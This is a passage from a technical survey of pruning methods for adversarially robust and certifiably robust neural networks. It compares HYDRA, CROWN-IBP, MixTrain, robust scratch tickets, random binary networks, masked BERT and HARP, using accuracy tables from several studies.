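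Magnitude pruning keeps the weights with the largest absolute values, so when all inputs vary equally, it leaves the widest range of any mask of the same size. This suggests that an interval loss should improve learned scores a lot.

Recent theory confirms that pruning narrows the ranges but doesn't guarantee the same for the final network. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) proves that deleting weights can never widen interval bounds, but notes that fine-tuning can widen them. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that control simulated robots. In its experiments, however, one walking robot's robustness rose at first and then collapsed beyond 50% sparsity.

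A certificate for a pruned network doesn't normally apply to the dense network it came from. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that it does if pruning changes each output by at most $\tau$ anywhere within the attack limit and the pruned network has a guaranteed margin above $2\tau$. At 99% sparsity, $\tau$ would probably be too large for this to help.

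### CROWN-IBP and MixTrain

Interval bounds are fast to compute but loose, because they ignore how units vary together. Zhang and colleagues found that training on these bounds alone often diverges, since the bounds are especially loose at the start of training. CROWN gives tighter bounds. It encloses each ReLU that could be either on or off between two straight lines, then works backward through the network to bound the output in terms of the pixels. Repeating this for every layer is too slow for training.

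CROWN-IBP combines the two by using intervals for the inner layers and one backward CROWN pass for the output. Its loss is

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L\big(-[(1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN}}]\big),$$

where $\underline{m}$ stands for the lower bounds on the margins and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the clean loss. Here $\beta$ sets the mix of the two bounds. It usually starts at 1, so that training begins with the tighter bound, and falls to 0 as the attack limit grows to its full size.

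Sehwag and colleagues followed this schedule over 60 epochs and certified the networks with plain intervals. For a limit of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues had instead kept the tighter bound throughout training and certified 54.0% of test images. The best dense CROWN-IBP network in the HYDRA experiments, which had a different architecture, reached 45.5%, so pruning did not start from the strongest available result.

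*MixTrain* (2018) also reduces the computation needed for certified training, by computing worst-case bounds for only a random sample of the training images and mixing the resulting loss with the ordinary loss. The HYDRA experiments set the sampling number to five for the smaller network and one for the larger. They used symbolic intervals to certify the results. These intervals express a unit's bounds as formulas in the pixels, which preserves some of the links between units.

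Both methods needed small networks without batch normalization, a common step that rescales each unit's output. CNN-small has about 210,000 weights and CNN-large about 2.46 million, so at 99% sparsity they keep about 2,100 and 24,600. The table gives certified accuracy at 2/255, again listing magnitude pruning before HYDRA.

| Training, network and dataset | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
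|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-small, CIFAR-10 | 42.0 | 42.4 / 42.9 | 40.3 / 40.0 | 17.3 / 29.5 |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-large, CIFAR-10 | 45.5 | 46.9 / 47.0 | 46.1 / 46.2 | 34.6 / 39.4 |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-small, SVHN | 40.8 | 40.3 / 40.6 | 34.8 / 36.7 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-large, SVHN | 47.1 | 48.5 / 48.9 | 47.2 / 47.6 | 38.2 / 42.8 |
| MixTrain, CNN-small, CIFAR-10 | 46.8 | 35.3 / 41.0 | 24.0 / 38.3 | 10.0 / 24.9 |
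| MixTrain, CNN-large, CIFAR-10 | 47.7 | 47.1 / 49.6 | 39.3 / 45.3 | 25.8 / 35.3 |
| MixTrain, CNN-small, SVHN | 48.4 | 41.6 / 45.7 | 19.6 / 33.7 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| MixTrain, CNN-large, SVHN | 56.9 | 57.0 / 57.9 | 19.6 / 53.7 | 19.6 / 19.6 |

The repeated 19.6% on SVHN is the score of a network that has collapsed completely and labels every house number as a 1, the most common digit. Clean and certified accuracy are equal in these cases because no attack can change the network's constant output. At 99% sparsity on SVHN, only CNN-large with CROWN-IBP still works, while both pruning methods collapse on CNN-small with CROWN-IBP and on both networks with MixTrain.

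### Where learned scores help most

HYDRA's lead, averaged across the four combinations of network and dataset, depends on the training method. The PGD row gives robust accuracy, and the other rows give certified accuracy.

| Training method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.9 | 4.2 | 10.9 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
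| MixTrain | 3.3 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

HYDRA's lead is largest with MixTrain, but half of its average lead at 95% sparsity comes from one case. On SVHN, HYDRA's network reached 53.7%, 34.1 points higher than the magnitude-pruned CNN-large, which collapsed. In such cases the learned mask mainly prevents training from failing. The lead shrinks at 99% sparsity because both methods collapse on SVHN.

With CROWN-IBP, learned scores barely improve on magnitude pruning until 99% sparsity, even though magnitude pruning leaves such wide ranges. This is likely because interval training already penalizes weights in proportion to their magnitude, through the term $|W|\,r$. A weight that stays large despite this is probably useful, so ranking by magnitude already reflects the certified loss. Sehwag and colleagues also note that CROWN-IBP and MixTrain both favor small weights.

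The search may have changed the masks too little, since many runs with these two methods used the low learning rate that tends to keep a mask close to magnitude pruning. But MixTrain's large gains show that the low rate doesn't always prevent improvement.

### Pruned networks that beat the dense one

Some pruned networks have higher certified accuracy than the dense networks they came from. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's CNN-large gains 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on SVHN with CROWN-IBP, and 1.9 and 1.0 respectively with MixTrain. Sehwag and colleagues interpret such gains as better generalization to new images. Magnitude pruning gives nearly the same gains with CROWN-IBP, so the learned mask is not the main cause there.

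Sparsity may not be the cause either. In another experiment with CROWN-IBP and CNN-large on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 45.5% for the dense network and between 45.9% and 46.1% for HYDRA's networks at every sparsity from 10% to 90%, so the gain barely varied with sparsity. Fine-tuning gives every pruned network 100 more epochs of training, which could account for the improvement. Training the dense network for another 100 epochs would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

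This experiment also gives 46.1% at 90% sparsity, while the main results give 47.0% for what appears to be the same setting. A difference of less than one percentage point between two masks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Pruning a large network seems to work better than training a small one. At 90% sparsity, CNN-large keeps about 246,000 weights, only slightly more than CNN-small has. With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, it certifies 47.0% of images, compared with 42.0% for the dense CNN-small. Magnitude pruning does almost as well at 46.9%, so most of the advantage comes from starting with a large network. *VeriCompress* (2022), by contrast, reports that small certified networks trained from scratch can beat pruned ones, including HYDRA's, if the method also searches for a suitable architecture.

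### Later tests against magnitude pruning

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) challenge HYDRA's certified results most directly in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* They ran HYDRA's released code with CROWN-IBP and CNN-large on SVHN, and magnitude pruning outperformed HYDRA at every sparsity they tested.

| Sparsity | Magnitude, 2020 | HYDRA, 2020 | Magnitude, 2022 | HYDRA, 2022 |
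|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| 95% | 47.2 | 47.6 | 45.6 | 44.2 |
| 99% | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 44.1 |

The results differ most for magnitude pruning at 99% sparsity, which scored 9.3 points higher in 2022 than in 2020, while HYDRA's result changed by only 1.3 points. The 2020 baseline may have come from an unusually poor run, but the 2022 figures also look noisy, since magnitude pruning does better at 99% sparsity than at 95%. Neither study gives margins of error for this comparison. Together, the results give little reason to prefer learned scores with CROWN-IBP at 90% or 95% sparsity, and make their advantage at 99% uncertain.

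Li and colleagues also compared several pruning methods on a seven-layer network with a related form of certified training. They pruned in 16 rounds and reset the remaining weights to their initial values after each one. They certified the networks with a slower verifier that splits hard cases into smaller ones. The table gives each method's best certified accuracy across all sparsities, averaged over five runs.

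| Dataset and limit | Dense | Magnitude | HYDRA | Magnitude with stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 68.8 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| SVHN, 2/255 | 62.0 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 43.0 | 50.1 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 31.5 |

Magnitude pruning outperforms HYDRA in every row, but never by more than two points, and each test used only 200 images. Resetting the weights also removes one of HYDRA's strengths, because HYDRA chooses its mask to suit the trained values. The best method in the table adds a training loss that discourages units from having ranges that cross zero, which make verification harder. It then prunes by magnitude. As with ADMM, the loss can influence which weights survive without a separate score for each one.

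The ranking was less consistent when the same group trained the networks on attacked images and then tried to certify them. With 3% of the weights left, HYDRA certified 41.5% of SVHN images and magnitude pruning 31.0%. The two tied at 23.5% on CIFAR-10, and magnitude pruning led on FashionMNIST by 39.0% to 33.5%. The dense networks certified 2% or less, largely because they have so many uncertain units that the verifier can't finish within its five-minute limit. The gains over the dense networks therefore reflect easier verification as well as any change in robustness. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell from 82% to about 60%.

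### Certified training that anticipates pruning

Certified training losses have changed since the 2020 experiments. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), interval bounds are still the usual choice, but recent methods combine them with adversarial training. One such method, SABR, finds an attacked image and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it, which keeps the bounds tighter.

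*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents CACTUS, a method that uses SABR to prepare a dense network for pruning. For each batch, CACTUS prunes a copy of the network by weight size at a randomly chosen sparsity of 25%, 50% or 75%. It then updates the dense network on the average loss of the full and pruned versions. Users can later prune the network to different sparsities without retraining it. Unlike HYDRA, which learns a mask for fixed weights, CACTUS trains the weights to suit a simple pruning rule.

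The two researchers also reran HYDRA on CIFAR-10 at 50% and 70% sparsity. At a limit of 8/255, HYDRA certified 31.3% and 26.3% of images, while CACTUS certified 34.7% and 32.5%. Deleting the smallest weights in each layer of an ordinary SABR network gave 34.5% and 31.7%. But HYDRA's dense network certified only 29.1%, against 35.1% for the SABR network, even though the paper describes SABR as the starting point for both. At 2/255, where the dense networks were closer, CACTUS certified 63% and 65%, HYDRA about 62% and 61%, and magnitude pruning without fine-tuning 58% and 57%.

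At 99% sparsity and a limit of 2/255, CACTUS certified 18.5% of images and the pruned SABR network certified 15.7%. HYDRA was not part of this test. Its CROWN-IBP network from 2020 certified 39.4% at the same limit and sparsity, but it had a different architecture and 100 epochs of fine-tuning. At 2/255, CACTUS leads SABR by exactly 2.78 points at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the three results were measured separately.

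## Robust masks in networks not trained for robustness

HYDRA normally uses the same robust loss to train the dense network, search for the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights, so any of these steps could be responsible for the final robustness. Several experiments isolate the mask by freezing weights from ordinary training or random initialization, searching for a mask on attacked images, and skipping fine-tuning. Any robustness the pruned network gains over the dense one must then come from the choice of which weights to delete.

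### Masks and weights trained on different losses

Sehwag and colleagues trained three dense VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10: one on clean images, one on PGD attacks, and one with the noise-stability loss for randomized smoothing. In each network they searched for three masks, one with each of these losses. Every mask deleted half of the weights. The table gives each pruned network's score on the measure that matches its mask's loss.

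| Training of the weights | Clean accuracy, mask trained on clean images | Robust accuracy, mask trained on attacks | Certified accuracy, mask trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.0 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| PGD attacks | 94.1 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
| Noise | 93.7 | 48.8 | 60.7 |

The dense network trained on clean images had 0% robust accuracy, and deleting half of its weights with a learned mask raised this to 43.5%. The adversarially trained dense network reached 51.9%, so the mask alone achieved more than four-fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. These figures were measured with PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower them somewhat.

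The trained weights still matter, since masks trained on attacks gave 7.9 points more robust accuracy in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one.

In the last column, the mask in the adversarially trained network did best, certifying 63.6% of images. The third network certified 61.1% before pruning and 60.7% after, even though its weights had been trained for smoothing. On SVHN, a mask in an adversarially trained network certified 61.3%, compared with 60.1% for a dense network trained for smoothing. Adversarial training may leave wide margins around the images, which a mask trained on noise can then use. Sehwag and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as having no verifiable robustness, but they give no certified accuracy for the dense adversarially trained network, so it is unclear how much the mask added.

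### How deleting weights can replace training

A mask can hold a lot of information. The number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of $N$ weights to keep is about

$$\log_2\binom{N}{k}\approx N\,H(k/N),\qquad H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

For VGG16, which has 15.3 million weights, this comes to about 15.3 million bits at 50% sparsity and 1.2 million at 99%, so a search at 50% sparsity has to set about twelve times as many bits as one at 99%.

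Keeping some random weights and removing others can also approximate the effect of training. Suppose a connection should have weight 0.35, and a random network has five parallel connections with weights 0.7, −0.4, 0.25, −0.9 and 0.55. The first, fourth and fifth add up to exactly 0.35. Each additional connection doubles the number of possible sums, so a modest number of random weights can usually approximate any one trained weight closely.

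The strong lottery ticket hypothesis extends this idea to whole networks, holding that a large random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without weight training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites an earlier proof that pruning a sufficiently large random network can approximate any target network. According to *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023), later proofs require the random network to be only logarithmically wider than the target.

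The same reasoning applies to robustness. If the pruned network's outputs stay close enough to those of a robust target on every allowed input, the pruned network is robust too. But the proofs show only that a suitable mask exists, and gradient descent may not find it.

### Robust scratch tickets

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, searched for such masks in random networks. They used HYDRA's objective but replaced the trained weights with random ones that never change. The search used a seven-step PGD attack, ran for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, and kept the same share of weights in every layer. They call the resulting subnetworks robust scratch tickets.

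At 80% sparsity, a ticket in a randomly initialized ResNet-18 had robust accuracy 2.1 points lower under 20-step PGD than the adversarially trained dense network, which scored 50.2%. Its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. In the larger WideResNet-32, a ticket with a tenth of the weights reached 51.4% robust accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the trained dense network.

Performance fell at both extremes of sparsity. If the mask keeps nearly all the weights, the network is almost the same as the original random one, which performs at chance. If the mask removes nearly all of them, too few remain to represent a robust classifier.

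Fu and colleagues reported AutoAttack tests of scratch tickets in their appendix, although the survey by Piras and colleagues lists the method as untested with AutoAttack.

| Sparsity | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarially trained | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| 30% | 42.2 | 44.5 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 48.3 |
| 70% | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| 80% | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| 90% | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| 95% | 45.8 | 48.9 |

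The tickets remain robust under the stronger attack, and at 95% sparsity both come within a point of the dense network. But at 80%, the ResNet-18 ticket trails by 3.8 points, more than under PGD. The results don't vary smoothly with sparsity, so differences of two or three points between neighboring rows probably mean little. The 43.9 for WideResNet-32 may be an error, because raising the attack limit to 12/255 lowered it by only 0.2 points, compared with three to six for the other networks in its column.

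### Scratch tickets on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared tickets in large random networks with a smaller ResNet-18 that they trained adversarially. Each ticket had slightly fewer weights than the ResNet-18's 11.2 million.

| Network | Sparsity | Clean / robust at 2/255 | Clean / robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained | 0% | 56.3 / 37.1 | 50.4 / 25.5 |
| ResNet-50, random | 60% | 53.8 / 35.2 | 46.4 / 22.0 |
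| ResNet-101, random | 75% | 60.6 / 40.7 | 54.8 / 26.7 |

The ResNet-101 ticket does better than the trained network at both limits, while the ResNet-50 ticket does worse at both. A bigger random network gives the search more weights to choose from, as the theory suggests, but a ResNet-101 also has many more layers than a ResNet-18. The table therefore compares architectures as well as ways of setting the weights.

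HYDRA's ImageNet results show that a network with trained weights can match one with random weights while keeping far fewer of them. At 4/255, HYDRA's ResNet-50 had 47.1% clean and 21.4% robust accuracy with 5% of its weights, while the ResNet-50 with random weights needed 40% for about the same performance. The two studies used different training and attacks, but HYDRA's test attack had more steps, so the attack is unlikely to have favored HYDRA.

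### How much the weights under the mask matter

Fu and colleagues also adversarially fine-tuned the weights after finding the mask. When 1% to 20% of the weights remained, this changed robust accuracy by −0.2 to 3.5 points, so the mask search alone had already produced most of the robust accuracy that these networks reached after fine-tuning.

In another test, they kept the mask, drew new random weights and trained those adversarially. With 5% to 20% of the weights left, the trained networks were no more robust than the untrained tickets, and sometimes less so. At 99% sparsity in WideResNet-32, however, training the new weights gave better results than the original ticket. This fits the fact that there are fewer possible masks at 99% sparsity, so the mask holds much less information and leaves more for the weights to learn.

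The same search also works in trained networks. Masks in adversarially trained networks were the most robust at every sparsity, followed by masks in networks with random weights, then masks in networks trained on clean images.

To explain this, Fu and colleagues measured how much random noise on an image changed the output of the last convolutional layer. The change was large in the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and small in the adversarially trained one. Ordinary training may create features that react strongly to small changes in the image, and a mask would then have to remove those features. The distribution of weight sizes may also matter, because the random weights in this comparison all had the same absolute value within a layer, unlike trained weights.

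### Choosing the random weights

Fu and colleagues tried four ways of drawing the weights. The best on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was the signed constant that edge-popup also uses. Each weight in a layer is $+c$ or $-c$ with equal probability, where

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-r)}},$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit and $r$ is the sparsity. A pruned unit sums about $n(1-r)$ inputs, so the variance of its sum is roughly $n(1-r)c^2$ times the mean squared input. ReLU removes about half of the signal, and the 2 in the formula for $c$ makes up for that. With 576 inputs, $c$ is 0.059 in a dense layer and 0.59 at 99% sparsity.

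The mask can keep only a limited number of weights, and equal sizes probably help by ensuring that none of these is too small to matter. If weights follow a bell curve centered at zero, about 38% of them lie within half a standard deviation of zero. If every weight in a layer is instead plus or minus the same constant, all of them have the same potential effect and differ only in sign and position in the network.

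The kind of mask also matters. Masks that remove whole rows of a filter or whole kernels still produced robust tickets, though weaker ones, while masks that remove whole channels failed. Fu and colleagues reason that a large block of random weights is unlikely to extract a useful feature by luck. Channel masks also allow far fewer choices, which fits this result. A layer of 3 by 3 filters that connects 256 channels to 256 others has 589,824 weights, so a mask on individual weights can encode almost 590,000 bits, while a mask that keeps half of the 256 input channels can encode only about 252.

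### Switching between tickets

An attack on one ticket often fails on another ticket of different sparsity from the same random network. Fu and colleagues turned this into a defense that picks one of six tickets at random for each prediction. The tickets share their weights, so each one adds only a mask, which takes about 3% of the storage of the full network.

With ResNet-18, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 50.2% for the trained dense network to 63.9% for the random switch. Much of this gain came from attackers choosing the wrong ticket. Robust accuracy fell to 57.6% when the attack used gradients from all six tickets. Under AutoAttack, it was 51.9%, compared with 46.4% for the dense network. The real gain is therefore probably at most about five points, and an attack that combined AutoAttack's methods with gradients from all the tickets might reduce it further. Switching also lowered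 clean accuracy from 81.7% to 77.5%.

### Weights of plus or minus one

*Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) simplified the weights further by setting each to +1 or −1 at random. Each weight then takes one bit to store and needs no multiplication. The main network was a ResNet-34 with 21.3 million weights. The normalization layers had no trainable parameters, so the search adjusted only the scores. All robust accuracies below are from AutoAttack.

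Equal shares cause trouble in small layers at high sparsity. The first layer has 1,728 weights, and at 99% sparsity it would keep only 17. Liu and colleagues therefore set the number of weights $m_i$ that layer $i$ keeps in proportion to a power of its size $n_i$:

$$m_i\propto n_i^{\,p},\qquad 0\le p\le 1.$$

With $p=1$, every layer keeps the same fraction of its weights. With $p=0$, every layer keeps the same number of weights, or all of them if it has fewer. At 99% sparsity, $p=0.1$ keeps every weight in the first layer, while each of the largest layers keeps about 7,300 of its 2.4 million weights, or 0.3%.

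| Sparsity | $p=0$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 42.9 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 15.0 | 32.7 | 43.2 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 28.1 | 42.8 | 42.1 |
| 95% | 41.6 | 42.7 | 43.6 | 41.1 |
| 99% | 44.6 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 34.6 |
| 99.8% | 35.0 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 20.6 |

At 50% sparsity, keeping the same number of weights in every layer fails completely because roughly the first half of the layers lose no weights. The weights are random and only the mask is learned, so those layers stay untrained. At 99% sparsity, keeping the same fraction of weights in every layer is the problem instead, because it leaves the small layers with too few.

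These results also show that a rule allowing more masks does not always perform better. Liu and colleagues proved that equal shares come close to maximizing the number of possible masks at any overall sparsity, while equal numbers maximize an upper bound on the number of paths from input to output. At 99% sparsity, equal shares did about ten points worse than $p=0.1$. A search needs many masks to choose from, but enough of them must also carry the signal from input to output.

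### The last normalization layer and the range of the scores

Changing the weights from a small constant to 1 shouldn't affect the predictions, because normalization layers cancel the scale of earlier layers and the change only multiplies the final layer's outputs by a common factor. But the loss depends on that factor, which Liu and colleagues put at 16 for a final layer with 512 inputs and no pruning.

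When there are two classes and the correct class's output is higher by 1, the loss gradient at the output has a magnitude of about 0.27. Multiplying the outputs by 16 shrinks it to about 10⁻⁷, so correctly classified images barely change the scores. For misclassified images, the gradient that reaches earlier layers becomes too large. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding another normalization layer just before the loss, which divides out the factor.

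They tested the layer at 99% sparsity with $p=0.1$. The starting scores were random numbers between $-a$ and $a$.

| $a$ | Without the last normalization layer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33.1 | 45.1 |
| 0.01 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 41.0 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 44.4 |

Changing the range of the scores shifts robust accuracy by up to ten points without the layer, but even a thousandfold change shifts it by less than one point with the layer. Rescaling the scores normally acts like changing the learning rate. The searches ran for 400 epochs with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the starting scores and so probably reduces their influence.

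This tolerance may depend on the layer budgets. At 99% sparsity, with equal shares and the extra layer, robust accuracy was 34.6% for $a=0.01$ but 30.6% for $a=0.001$. Signed-constant weights, whose starting scores had a larger range in every layer, gave 39.3%. The normalization layers should make the size of the weights irrelevant here, so the starting scores are the most likely cause of these differences. However, Liu and colleagues give no margins of error.

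### Random binary weights compared with HYDRA

Liu and colleagues also ran HYDRA and scratch tickets on the same ResNet-34 at 99% sparsity.

| Method | Weights | Layer budgets | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | Trained | – | 400 | 43.3 |
| Small dense network | Trained | – | 400 | 42.0 |
| HYDRA | Trained | Equal shares | 110 | 40.5 |
| HYDRA | Trained | $p=0.1$ | 110 | 42.7 |
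| Scratch ticket | Random | Equal shares | 100 | 35.0 |
| Binary network | Random, ±1 | Equal shares | 400 | 34.6 |
| Binary network | Random, ±1 | $p=0.1$ | 400 | 45.1 |

The best binary network beats HYDRA by 2.3 points, but HYDRA was trained for only about a quarter as long. With equal shares, HYDRA leads by 5.9 points despite its shorter training, so trained weights still help considerably at this sparsity.

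The comparison is fairer on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the binary network trained for 100 epochs and HYDRA for 110. HYDRA reached 43.2% and the binary network 33.0%. On CIFAR-10, HYDRA also led slightly with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The binary networks have a clear advantage only when every method must use one-bit weights. HYDRA then drops to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34 and 18.2% on ImageNet100.

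The small dense network has about 201,000 weights, slightly fewer than the pruned networks keep. Without any pruning, it reaches 42.0%, close to both HYDRA and the binary network. The paper's main table gives 38.8% for this network, but the appendix lists that figure for another small design. The binary network's lead over the trained dense ResNet-34 also depends on the training method, since a different adversarial loss raised the dense network to 49.1%.

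### Patterns in the learned masks

The masks that Liu and colleagues found at 99% sparsity don't look random. Between two consecutive layers of the ResNet-34, about 40% of the channels had no weights left. Random deletion would almost never empty a channel in layers of this size. The kept weights also clustered within kernels. In a layer with 65,536 kernels of nine weights, random deletion should leave about eight kernels with three weights and almost none with four. The learned mask left many kernels with more than three weights and a few with all nine.

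The empty output channels of the first layer matched the empty input channels of the second. HYDRA's update rule may partly explain this. Once a channel loses all its outgoing weights, the scores of its incoming weights receive no gradient, and weight decay shrinks them until other weights replace them in the mask. The mask may therefore settle on a narrower network inside the original one. A budget of 1% of the weights would be spread very thinly across all the channels, so emptying some leaves more weights for the others.

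### Why random starting scores work here

Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA needs initial scores proportional to the trained weights, but the binary networks do well with random initial scores. When all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude, scaled initialization would give every score the same absolute value, so the initial scores couldn't rank the weights.

Starting the search from a random mask also does no harm in a random network, because the result is just another random network. In a trained network, a random mask at 99% sparsity destroys most of what the network learned, and the search must then rebuild a working network from weights that were trained for the full one.

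Search length also matters. HYDRA's searches from random scores ran for 20 epochs, compared with 160 for scratch tickets on CIFAR-10 and 400 for the binary networks. When Piras and colleagues searched for scratch tickets for only 20 epochs, their ResNet-18 tickets scored about 33% to 35% under AutoAttack, and their VGG16 tickets were close to chance on CIFAR-10. Twenty epochs therefore seem too few to find a good mask from scratch, although they are enough to improve one that is already good.

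Random starts may therefore seem to fail in HYDRA mainly because a better alternative exists. At 99% sparsity with equal shares, HYDRA's VGG16 reached 36.4% to 36.8% under PGD from random scores. The binary ResNet-34 reached 34.6% under AutoAttack with the same budgets. The networks and attacks differ, but a random start seems to lose much of the benefit of trained weights and give a result similar to searching an untrained network.

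### Masks for a pretrained language model

The masks that Zheng and colleagues learned for BERT also start from weights not trained to resist attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning follows the mask search, so these experiments don't fully isolate the mask's effect, but they do separate the effect of learning a mask from that of the adversarial loss.

Their search uses random gates instead of a straight-through estimator. Each weight has a trainable number that controls how likely its gate is to be open. For each gate, the search draws a value between 0 and 1, rescales it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Many gates are then exactly open or closed, while the rest still pass a gradient. A penalty on open gates encourages sparsity. After 20 epochs, the method deletes the weights whose gates are least likely to be open.

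The table gives accuracy under an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The second column of results shows accuracy when repeated magnitude pruning is used instead of the learned mask, and the third shows accuracy when the mask is learned without the adversarial loss.

| Dataset | Sparsity | Full method | Magnitude pruning | No adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB movie reviews | 20% | 55.6 | 15.1 | 5.4 |
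| AG News articles | 40% | 28.5 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| SST-2 movie reviews | 30% | 26.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |

Both the learned mask and the adversarial loss are necessary here. A mask learned without the adversarial loss was even less robust than the magnitude mask, although clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

Zheng and colleagues also kept the learned masks but replaced the pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning. Accuracy under attack fell to 0.2% on IMDB, 0.4% on AG News and 2.1% on SST-2. In the similar test with scratch tickets, adversarial training followed the replacement, and the new weights did become robust. The pattern of kept connections therefore makes a network robust only if it fits the frozen weights or if robust training adapts new weights to it.

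## HARP and the choice of how much to prune in each layer

HYDRA makes every layer keep the same share of its weights, which harms small layers most. The first layer of VGG16 has 1,728 weights in 64 filters. At 99% sparsity it keeps 17 weights, so at least 47 filters have no weights left. At 99.9% it keeps about two, and the other 15 layers must classify the image using only what passes through those two weights. Yet keeping the whole first layer would use only about 1% of the 153,000 weights that the network keeps at 99% sparsity.

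Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, traced this kind of damage in a small network that classifies internet traffic and has 192 weights in its first layer. Deleting the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer left the first layer with 38 weights and cut 46% of its filters off from the input. The average F1 score, which combines how many members of a class the network finds with how often its label is right, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas left the first layer intact and pruned the rest as before, the score fell by only 0.013. Biswas did not test the network on adversarial examples, but pruning every layer by the same share also leaves a small first layer with too few weights in a robust network.

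Zhao and Wressnegger presented HARP in 2023 to remove this limit. HARP trains importance scores as HYDRA does, and adds one trainable number per layer that sets how much of that layer to prune. For VGG16, this adds 16 numbers to the 15.3 million scores. As in HYDRA, the weights stay frozen during the search and are fine-tuned afterwards.

### How HARP trains the budgets

HARP looks for the scores $s$ and the budget parameters $r$ together:

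$$\min_{r,\,s}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot M(r,s),\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]+\gamma\,L_{\text{size}}.$$

The first term is the robust loss of the masked network. The second is a penalty for keeping too many weights, and $\gamma$ sets its importance.

A budget has to stay between zero and one, but gradient descent works best on a number that can take any value. HARP therefore passes each layer's parameter $r_l$ through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into a fixed range:

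$$a_l=a_{\min}+(1-a_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-r_l}}.$$

Here $a_l$ is the budget of layer $l$, and $a_{\min}$ is a floor at one tenth of the overall target $a_t$. For 99% sparsity, $a_t$ is 0.01 and $a_{\min}$ is 0.001. Every layer starts with a budget of 0.1, so the search begins with ten times as many weights as it may finally keep. Solving the formula for $r_l$ gives the starting parameter:

$$r_l=\ln\frac{0.1-0.001}{1-0.1}=\ln 0.11\approx-2.2.$$

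Zhao and Wressnegger added the floor so that no layer is pruned away entirely, but it protects large layers better than small ones. It guarantees about 2,360 weights to a layer with 2.36 million, and fewer than two to VGG16's first layer.

The penalty compares the number of weights kept, $K$, with the number allowed, which is $a_t$ times the total $N$:

$$L_{\text{size}}=\max\Big(\frac{K}{a_tN}-1,\ 0\Big).$$

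If the target is to keep 1% of the weights, HARP's penalty is 9 when 10% are kept, 2 when 3% are kept, and zero when 1% or less are kept, so pruning beyond the target doesn't reduce the penalty further.

Both sets of parameters receive gradients through the straight-through estimator. The gradient for a score is $\theta_jg_j$, as in HYDRA. For a budget, HARP combines the same products over the whole layer:

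$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l}\approx\frac{da_l}{dr_l}\sum_{j\in l}\theta_jg_j.$$

If the weights in a layer would together lower the attacked loss, the sum is negative and the budget grows. This signal is crude because the sum counts every weight in the layer, while a slightly larger budget restores only the weights just below the cutoff. In the earlier example with four weights, the products 0.08, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.05 add up to 0.23, so the budget would shrink a little. But the best change was a swap that kept the same number of weights, and such swaps have to come from changes in the scores.

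The penalty pushes down each layer's budget in proportion to the layer's size, because $K$ is the sum of each layer's size times its budget. In VGG16, it pushes about 1,365 times as hard on the budget of a layer with 2.36 million weights as on that of the first layer. Small layers can therefore keep a large share of their weights with almost no increase in the penalty.

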